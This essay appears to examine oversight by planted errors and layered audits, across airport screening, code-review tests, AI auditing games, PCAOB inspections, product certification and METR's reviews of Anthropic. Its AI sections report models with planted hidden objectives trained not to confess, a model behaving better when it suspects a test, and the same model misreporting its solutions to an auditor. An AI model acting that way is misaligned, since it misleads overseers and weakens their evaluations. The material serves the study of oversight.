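Airports plant errors on a much larger scale. In *threat image projection*, an X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the machine immediately shows whether it had added one. European Union rules require more training for screeners whose scores are too low, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

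*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores predict how well screeners detect real prohibited items. It compared scores from almost 1.2 million planted images, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people posing as passengers carried such items in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

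But screeners found only 79 per cent of the covert items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The planted images therefore helped to identify the better screeners, though they overstated how well screeners performed overall. For the regress, overall performance usually matters more than rank, because a company deciding whether to release a system needs to know how many errors its reviewers missed.

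Even ranking the screeners takes a lot of data. In the first half-year, a rough comparison required 93 images per screener, and the standard that Buser and colleagues recommend when a score affects someone's job required 159. By the last half-year, that standard required 324, because most screeners were doing well and were harder to tell apart. Many labelling tasks probably don't last long enough to test each rater that many times. On a test of 20 gold questions, a rater who catches 80 per cent of errors on average could score from 12 to 19, so a company that dismissed everyone below 15 would dismiss many good raters because of bad luck.

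Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the scores rose because of experience, training, better hiring or screeners' growing familiarity with the images. Each of the airport's two collections held about 1,000 images, showing each threat from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

Screeners can also recognise a planted image because it looks wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from a European airport. They judged 34 per cent to be flawed or implausible. For example, one showed a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe, and another showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for bags, so airports could avoid many unrealistic images by planting more threats in bags.

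The flaws had only a small effect on detection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same images. The screeners detected about 6.5 percentage points more of the threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them, but an impossible position made no measurable difference. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Odd-looking images therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap between planted images and covert tests. Another possible explanation is that the covert items were harder to see.

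### Rare targets and tired screeners

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Real bombs are far rarer than one bag in a hundred. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, planted images of threats appeared in nearly 3 per cent of bags, which should make screeners more likely to find a real threat.

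This makes planting useful even if nobody looks at the scores, but it also makes the scores harder to interpret. A catch rate measured while 3 per cent of items are faulty applies only while the planting continues. If the medicines company tests its raters every January and then stops, the January catch rate will probably be higher than the rate for the rest of the year.

The machine's feedback can also mislead screeners. When it shows that the machine added nothing to a bag, a screener may conclude that the bag is safe, although the feedback shows only that the suspicious shape wasn't a test. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend frequent covert tests as well, to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

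When planted errors appear also affects the result. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of airport screeners in which the share of planted images they found fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy work, then fell faster as the shift went on. The European Union limits X-ray screening to 20 minutes at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. A company that puts all its gold questions at the start of a shift would miss any later decline.

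### Testers who are trying to win

Covert tests by the US government produced far worse results. In 2015, teams from the Department of Homeland Security posed as passengers and tried to get mock explosives and banned weapons through American airport checkpoints. Screeners from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) failed 67 of 70 tests, according to the ABC News report *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). Two years later, Fortune (2017) put the failure rate at about 80 per cent.

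The American teams set out to beat the system, and the difficulty of the items can greatly change a catch rate, so the results do not show that the European screeners were about 20 times better. In the statistical model of Buser and colleagues, a typical screener who has an 82 per cent chance of passing an easy covert test has only about a 35 per cent chance of passing one in the hardest category. The airport's staff reviewed the difficulty of each test after seeing the outcome, which may exaggerate the contrast. Because testers can change the catch rate so much through their choice of items, a single rate means little without a description of what they planted.

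In 2015, the TSA found deficiencies in its process for covertly testing its screeners, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The public version of the report leaves out the test results because the TSA considered them classified or sensitive. This is reasonable, since a list of what gets through would help smugglers, but it means the public has to trust GAO's judgement of the TSA's tests.

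### Bugs written to fool a critic

OpenAI used planted errors to compare human and AI reviewers of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to add subtle bugs to the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

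The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers for training. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because some lacked specialist knowledge or faced a very difficult bug.

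A reviewer can catch more bugs simply by making more comments, but this also produces more false alarms. CriticGPT reported nonexistent problems much more often than people did. People who worked with its suggestions fell in between because they deleted many of the bad ones. The researchers would have missed these false alarms if they had counted only the planted bugs each reviewer caught.

After planting a bug, a contractor ranked three AI reviews alongside their own description of the bug, and typically rated that description higher than an independent rater did. Raters who compared reviews of the same code agreed with each other more often when they had a written description of the bug. This is good evidence for the main advantage of planted items, which is that people who struggle to judge a review unaided can judge it better when they know what it should have found.

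The planted bugs seem to have exaggerated the AI's advantage. Raters preferred the AI's reviews to human ones more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs, but 63 per cent of the time on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself. The comparison is slightly unfair to the AI, because a human rater had already caught each of the natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues describe the planted bugs as more severe on average, harder for people to find, and quite different from the mistakes language models really make.

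They also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person re-examined the answer using the AI's review, and marked it down substantially in 24 per cent of cases. When a second rater re-read "flawless" answers without an AI review, the figure was 6 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the AI had selected suspicious answers. Even so, the test showed, without using planted errors, that a second human reading missed many errors that people could recognise once they were pointed out.

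Testing with natural errors avoids the problem that planted errors may not resemble real ones, but brings back the problem that the test can include only errors someone has found. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an automated monitor to detect cheating by AI agents, it estimated how much the monitor missed by running it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand. Any kind of cheating that both staff and the monitor miss is absent from such a collection, and AISI treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

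### Hidden behaviour in a trained model

Auditors of an AI model may look for a tendency rather than a wrong answer, and testers can plant tendencies too. In a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the reward models used in AI training, even when users wouldn't want it. They then ran an *auditing game*, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams identified it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. The game showed that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but four attempts at one objective can't establish a catch rate.

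In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what it was hiding. Another AI model judged whether any guess was right.

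The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its runs when it used only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second model write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools for looking inside the model helped less, and one intended to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. Testing an auditor's tools separately is not enough to show how well the auditor will perform. Some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the investigator, which might ignore the evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

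The 58 per cent comes from a task easier than a real audit, because the investigator had ten guesses and could take for granted that there was a hidden behaviour to find. A real auditor has to decide whether a model has one at all. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the test can't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

The figure also depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, which implies about 31 per cent on those that had learned it from conversations. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and the same investigator. A dangerous tendency that arose by accident in ordinary training might be easier to find than either kind of planted behaviour, or much harder, and tests with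 planted behaviours can't show which.

Different auditors also missed different faults. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through many scenarios. With these summaries, the investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and its designers did not mean them to cover every fault. A company may learn more from running two different audits than from repeating the same one.

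### When the audited system recognises the test

When baggage screeners are tested with planted images, only the screeners can recognise the test, but in an audit of an AI model, the model may recognise it too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

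That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result, and it needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96 per cent of tests but only 5 per cent of real tasks, auditors will see almost nothing of how it normally behaves. If it is equally suspicious in both, they will see its normal behaviour, and the suspicion may even do some good, as it does for a screener who knows that any bag could be a test.

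There is some evidence that models act differently when they suspect a test. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal workings. An AI judge concluded that in 43 per cent of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's report gives little information on whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

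A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

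The same post shows how the model being tested can mislead a person auditing an automated grader. The grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating. Peralice at first took these for false alarms and nearly overruled the grader, because the model's own account of its solutions sounded innocent. A closer look showed that the grader was right, since the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had reported.

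AISI's tests of two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, found no spontaneous attempts to sabotage safety research. However, AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. If a system can recognise an audit, a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Having more people re-check the auditor's work doesn't solve this problem, because they would all be reading transcripts of the same tests.

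AI reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors too. McAleese and colleagues trained models to tell altered code from untouched code, as a check that the planted bugs weren't obvious. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size. A reviewer that could reliably tell them apart could earn a perfect score by being careful only with the planted bugs. A tester can make that harder by planting copies of real systems' errors in ordinary work, and by having a separate model try to pick them out before the reviewer sees them. But this only shows that the separate model couldn't spot the errors, so that model has to be at least as good at spotting them as the reviewer. The tester therefore again needs a checker as capable as the one below it.

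## What the inspection of auditors and certifiers has shown

A United States regulator has inspected the auditors of listed companies for more than 20 years. Its inspectors read an auditor's files after the audit and judge whether the work was good enough. Nobody plants errors in the companies' accounts, so the inspectors don't know in advance what the auditor should have found.

The chain starts with a company's managers, who draw up its accounts. An outside accounting firm audits the accounts. The company chooses and pays this firm, as Gujarat's factories once chose and paid their auditors. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Some proposals for auditing AI companies use the PCAOB as a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission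 (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget. Above the SEC are the courts, the president and Congress, and voters elect the president and Congress.

### How inspectors choose audits, and what it costs

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, for example because the client has just merged or owns assets that are hard to value. At the firms they inspect every year, they chose between 16 and 21 per cent of the inspected audits at random from 2022 to 2024. They read only selected parts of each audit, and the firm has no say in the selection.

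Inspectors should find more faults per file when they select audits by risk, while random selection shows the quality of ordinary audits and leaves auditors unsure which files will be inspected. In 2024 inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 37 per cent of the audits they selected by risk and 19 per cent of those they selected at random. A year earlier the figures were 40 and 39 per cent, so selecting by risk had been barely better than selecting at random at finding deficient audits.

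If a firm fails to fix weaknesses in its quality control within 12 months, the PCAOB publishes criticisms it had kept private. The PCAOB (2026) did this with two reports in September.

The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* implies spending of about $376 million in 2025. Staff made up 76 per cent of operating costs, and more than half of staff costs went on registration and inspections, according to Accounting Today. Inspectors reviewed about 880 audits that year, including audits of brokers, so these staff costs came to at least $160,000 per audit. A board member's PCAOB statement puts the value of American listed shares at more than $67 trillion, so the 2026 budget costs only about $5 for every $1 million of shares. Most of the money comes from a fee on listed companies and brokers, so the audit firms don't pay their own inspectors.

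### What a deficiency rate measures

The *Part I.A deficiency rate*, named after a section of the inspection report, is the figure that gets the most attention. It is the share of inspected audits in which inspectors judged that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The latest rates come from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). The six network firms are the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), BDO and Grant Thornton.

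| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Six US members of global networks | 34% | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

A rate of 23 per cent does not mean that 23 per cent of the companies published wrong accounts. An auditor who never visits the warehouse may sign off a stock figure that happens to be correct. Some deficiencies concern the auditor's separate opinion on a company's internal controls. Conversely, an auditor who follows every rule can still be fooled by a well-forged bank statement, and inspectors may then find nothing to criticise even though the accounts are wrong.

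When inspectors find an audit inadequate, they usually can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's work. The PCAOB staff explain that the auditor normally has to do more work to settle the question. So the firm that did the deficient audit finds out whether the deficiency mattered, and it has an interest in finding that it didn't. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit profession's own association, counts one restatement of accounts among 312 inspected audits in 2025 (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). That is somewhat reassuring, but the count leaves out misstatements that nobody has found.

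The overall rate also combines audits selected for risk with audits selected at random, and it includes only the deficiencies that inspectors noticed. Nobody tests inspectors with deliberately flawed audit files, so the share of deficiencies they catch is unknown.

### Better auditors or softer inspectors?

The Big Four's rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The 2025 rate of 8 per cent is therefore the lowest in six years.

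George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that audits improved so fast. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14 or 17 per cent, and puts the odds that luck explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. Firms can contest the findings in their draft reports before the board, then ask the SEC to review any that remain. Both stages are confidential. Kramer notes that the four reports all carried the same date in 2025, but that the 2026 reports were dated across nine weeks, with Ernst & Young's last. That firm's rate had fallen from 28 to 5 per cent, and both the PCAOB's new chairman and the SEC's chief accountant used to work there. Kramer asks whether they recused themselves. He admits that he is speculating, but thinks it even more speculative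 to attribute the whole fall to sudden improvement at all four firms at once.

Some of the improvement may well be real. PCAOB staff attributed the smaller fall in 2024 partly to more training, closer supervision and more in-person work at the larger firms. In 2025, the rate fell further at the smaller US firms that the PCAOB inspects every year than at the Big Four, which doesn't fit a simple explanation of favouritism towards powerful firms. The rate rose slightly, from 24 to 26 per cent, at foreign members of the global networks, whom a generally more lenient regulator would presumably have treated more leniently too. Audit regulators around the world also reported a small rise in findings in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Something changed in the United States in particular, but it could have been the auditors or the inspectors.

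The PCAOB's chairman says its staff are still working out what produced the results. Outsiders could help by re-inspecting a random sample of files from 2024 and 2025 without seeing the first inspectors' conclusions. They could then estimate how much the audits and the inspections had each changed. Independent researchers can't do this on their own because the law keeps inspection records confidential.

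### KPMG and the stolen list

In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results had been worse than its rivals', hired an official from the PCAOB, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the regulator planned to inspect that year. A second PCAOB employee passed on more information and then joined KPMG too. A third, who hoped for a job there, leaked the lists for the next two years. KPMG staff reviewed audits on the list again and revised some of the files, although the firm had already signed its opinions. Early in 2017 a KPMG partner who heard about the leak reported it, and the firm told the authorities.

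In January 2018, federal prosecutors charged three former PCAOB employees and three KPMG partners. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training tests and that some had lowered the pass mark, sometimes passing with fewer than a quarter of the answers right.

To see the effect of such a leak, suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits, 200 of them deficient, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 10 deficient ones. If the firm gets the list of chosen audits and repairs 8 of those 10, the inspectors see a deficiency rate of 4 per cent, while the true rate has only dropped from 20 per cent to 19.2. Although the sample was random, inspectors can no longer use it to judge the other 950 audits, and the people who did those audits no longer have reason to fear inspection.

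The failure was one of honesty rather than competence, since the inspectors' expertise is what made them worth hiring. Behind it was a lack of independence, because people who hoped to work for KPMG had access to the secret list KPMG most wanted. More inspectors would have meant more people who knew the list. Somebody inside the audited firm, whom Hurwicz would have called an intervenor, saved the system by speaking up despite having little to gain.

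The PCAOB has since reduced the deadline for completing audit files from 45 days after the report is issued to 14, partly to leave less opportunity for improper changes. Its chairman, however, wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients when selecting what to inspect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Firms know their clients best, but a firm that understood how inspectors used those assessments could steer them away from its worst work without having to steal anything.

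### Who checks the regulator

In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled on how many layers may separate the PCAOB from an elected official, in a case brought in part by a small Nevada audit firm that the PCAOB had criticised. At the time, the SEC could dismiss PCAOB members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court held that these two restrictions together left the president unable to hold the board to account. It removed the restriction on dismissing PCAOB members and let the board continue.

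In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The SEC's chairman acknowledged that absorbing the board would leave a $300 million shortfall, as Roland (2025) reports in *US SEC's Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*. The Senate removed the proposal, so the PCAOB kept its legal status, but the SEC replaced all but one of its members. The board concluded 28 audit cases in 2025 before its chair left in July and five in the rest of the year, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

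The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4 per cent, with a planned cut in staff from 864 to 817. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear, according to Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a rule that the largest audit firms must hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Dropping the rule would remove a layer of oversight. The SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard in November.

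A board member argued in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that falling deficiency rates justified a deeper budget cut, since an earlier chair had used rising rates to justify more money. If budgets follow deficiency rates, inspectors are much like Mishra's officers, who earn nothing when nobody offends. A regulator then has a reason to find more faults if it wants to grow, and fewer if its superiors want it to shrink.

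The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget as part of a renewed emphasis on fiscal discipline and regulatory oversight, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). SEC oversight can be a useful check on the PCAOB, but it allows the SEC to overrule honest inspectors as well as overzealous ones, and the confidentiality of the process makes it hard for outsiders to tell which has happened. Congress receives the PCAOB's annual report, including audited accounts, and Kramer thinks it could subpoena inspection records, though he also says congressional oversight has been weak for many years. Hurwicz hoped that voters could discipline the guardians at the top, but very few people choose a senator based on audit inspections.

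### Certifiers whose judges judge one another

The chain of oversight in European product safety is circular. Before a manufacturer can sell a lift or a gas boiler in the European Union, an independent certifier generally has to assess it. The law calls these certifiers *notified bodies* because national governments notify the European Commission of their names. Governments mostly rely on a national accreditation body to determine whether a certifier is competent. A 2008 EU regulation allows each country only one accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other countries.

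The accreditation bodies evaluate each other. Every few years, a team from other countries' bodies examines how a body works, watches its assessors on the job, and reports to a council of their association, European co-operation for Accreditation. If the body passes, the other member states have to accept its accreditations. A worldwide association of accreditation bodies evaluates the European association.

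This is Hurwicz's circle of guards with several dozen members instead of three. An explicit deal is harder to make because it would need many participants, and the ban on competition keeps accreditation bodies from attracting foreign customers by being lenient. The evaluators also understand the work, which a minister's office might not. But every evaluator's own employer will be evaluated later, so they can all go easy on each other without anyone proposing it. They also work from the same international standard, so any gap in it will recur in every evaluation.

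The regulation requires each government to monitor its own accreditation body, but also to take the utmost account of the peer evaluations when doing so. This monitoring therefore still depends largely on what accreditation bodies think of one another. Accidents, and tests of products that inspectors buy in shops, provide a better check because they don't depend on those opinions.

Before the PCAOB existed, the big American audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave a favourable review to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. Congress then replaced peer review with inspection by the PCAOB for the auditors of listed companies.

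### The implants that kept their certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, made silicone breast implants. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to assess its quality system, and TÜV's certificate allowed it to sell across the EU. PIP told TÜV that it used an approved medical silicone, but in most of its implants it used a cheaper gel of its own, made from silicone that was not approved for implants.

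TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never tested an implant or checked PIP's business records, which could have shown how little approved gel the company was buying. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures, French inspectors arrived without warning and found the unapproved gel. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted the founder of fraud in 2013.

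No bribe has come to light, and TÜV presented itself as another of PIP's victims. The inspection failed because it depended on the manufacturer's honesty and on the assumption that checking PIP's procedures was enough to check its implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal nevertheless held that TÜV had been negligent.

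Under the European court's ruling, an auditor who checked TÜV's work against the legal requirements could have approved all eight visits, so another layer of oversight might not have helped. The problem came to light because implants ruptured, which was too late for the women who had them. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples from production.

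### Where the trust goes

In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), the sociologist Susan Shapiro asked how people can rely on strangers who look after their money or know things they don't. Societies protect those who rely on them with rules, licences, insurance and professional watchdogs. But the watchdogs are also strangers who know things their clients don't, so somebody has to watch them too. Shapiro argued that each new control creates new opportunities for abuse. KPMG's list is a good example, because there was no such list to steal or sell before the PCAOB existed.

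Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a related argument about Britain in *The Audit Society* (1997). From the 1980s, audits spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not watch all that work directly, so they examined each organisation's own systems for controlling it, and organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. Power thought this moved trust from doctors and teachers to auditors and paperwork, and often produced comfort rather than knowledge. PIP fits this description closely, since TÜV examined a quality-control system that was in reasonable order on paper.

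The philosopher Onora O'Neill took up the same theme in *A Question of Trust*, the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002. O'Neill argued that lengthening a chain of guarantees doesn't improve it unless it ends with somebody trustworthy, and that constant demands for measurable results push professionals towards whatever gets measured. O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but with fewer targets, more freedom for professionals to run their own work, and independent judges with enough time and experience to assess that work and report honestly.

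All three argue persuasively that audit shifts trust from one party to another. They rely mostly on argument and examples, rather than measurements, to judge whether that shift is bad. Without an inspectorate, an investor with shares in 50 companies would have to trust 50 teams of auditors, each working for a client that can replace it. Trusting one inspectorate that doesn't depend on those clients may be a great improvement, even if nobody can fully check the inspectorate.

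### Whether inspection improves audits

The best evidence that inspection works comes from comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it couldn't. Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States but use auditors in their home countries, and for years some of those countries, including China, kept PCAOB inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

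Clients pay for their own audits and don't want warnings that they may not survive, so better paperwork alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the countries that kept inspectors out may have differed from the rest in other ways, and nervous auditors may issue some unnecessary warnings. Lamoreaux's measures are also indirect, since nobody had a list of which accounts were actually false.

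*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, examines how investors responded to PCAOB inspections. The inspections began to affect companies at different times, which made it possible to compare companies before and after. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses once inspection had begun, which suggests that investors found the figures more believable. Lamoreaux found that auditors who faced inspection behaved differently as well, which weakens the reply Power could make, that the investors' response is exactly the comfort he described.

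Much of this benefit probably comes from auditors doing better work because they expect to be inspected, including on the many audits that inspectors never review. If so, it depends on auditors believing that inspectors will report what they find. Doubts like Kramer's could therefore reduce the benefit even if they turn out to be wrong.

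## Outside audits of AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Unlike PCAOB inspectors, who can open an audit firm's files without its consent, the outsiders who examine advanced AI companies have mostly seen what the company chose to show them. The fullest public record of these outside examinations concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems.

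Anthropic's staff write a *risk report*, which estimates how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Other people at Anthropic review it. METR then reviews all or part of the report and publishes an opinion. METR is the top layer of oversight because no outside body inspects its files the way the PCAOB inspects Deloitte's.

### From confidential pilots to a desk in the office

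METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under confidentiality agreements, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By October 2025 it could do much more. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public version would leave out. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

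METR was more critical of the next report it examined for risks from automated research. In May 2026, it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its case about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

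METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood in late April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised a third if the public version differed in ways that mattered. METR's review seems to have improved the argument as well as assessing it, which is a good sign. It also carries a small risk, because a reviewer who has helped repair a report has some stake in finding the repaired version sound.

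Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covering August, bases its misalignment case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Relying on Claude's approval would be circular, but Claude might still point out a flaw that a person could confirm.

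METR's review of that part of the report came out on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact anything in the review. Anthropic did neither, and its comments changed no conclusions. The three reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. A review of this kind can find flaws in an argument but is unlikely to detect false numbers.

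A veto makes the published record harder to interpret even if it is never used. If a company commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the worst three, the public would see only seven fairly favourable ones. METR's critical review in May is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't veto reviews in this way.

METR had even less independence in pre-release tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

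Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

An outsider who has to ask for each file reveals where the audit is heading, much as KPMG learned from the stolen list where inspectors would look. Employee-like access could reduce this problem by letting the outsider browse files without asking. If they use company equipment, though, the company may still be able to see what they open.

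### What METR found in November

METR had begun a deeper investigation in August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

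METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Someone with only these figures could fairly argue that the acceleration was modest. METR had also seen evidence it found more informative, but it could not publish most of it.

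METR published a second document the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the August report had understated the acceleration. METR also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

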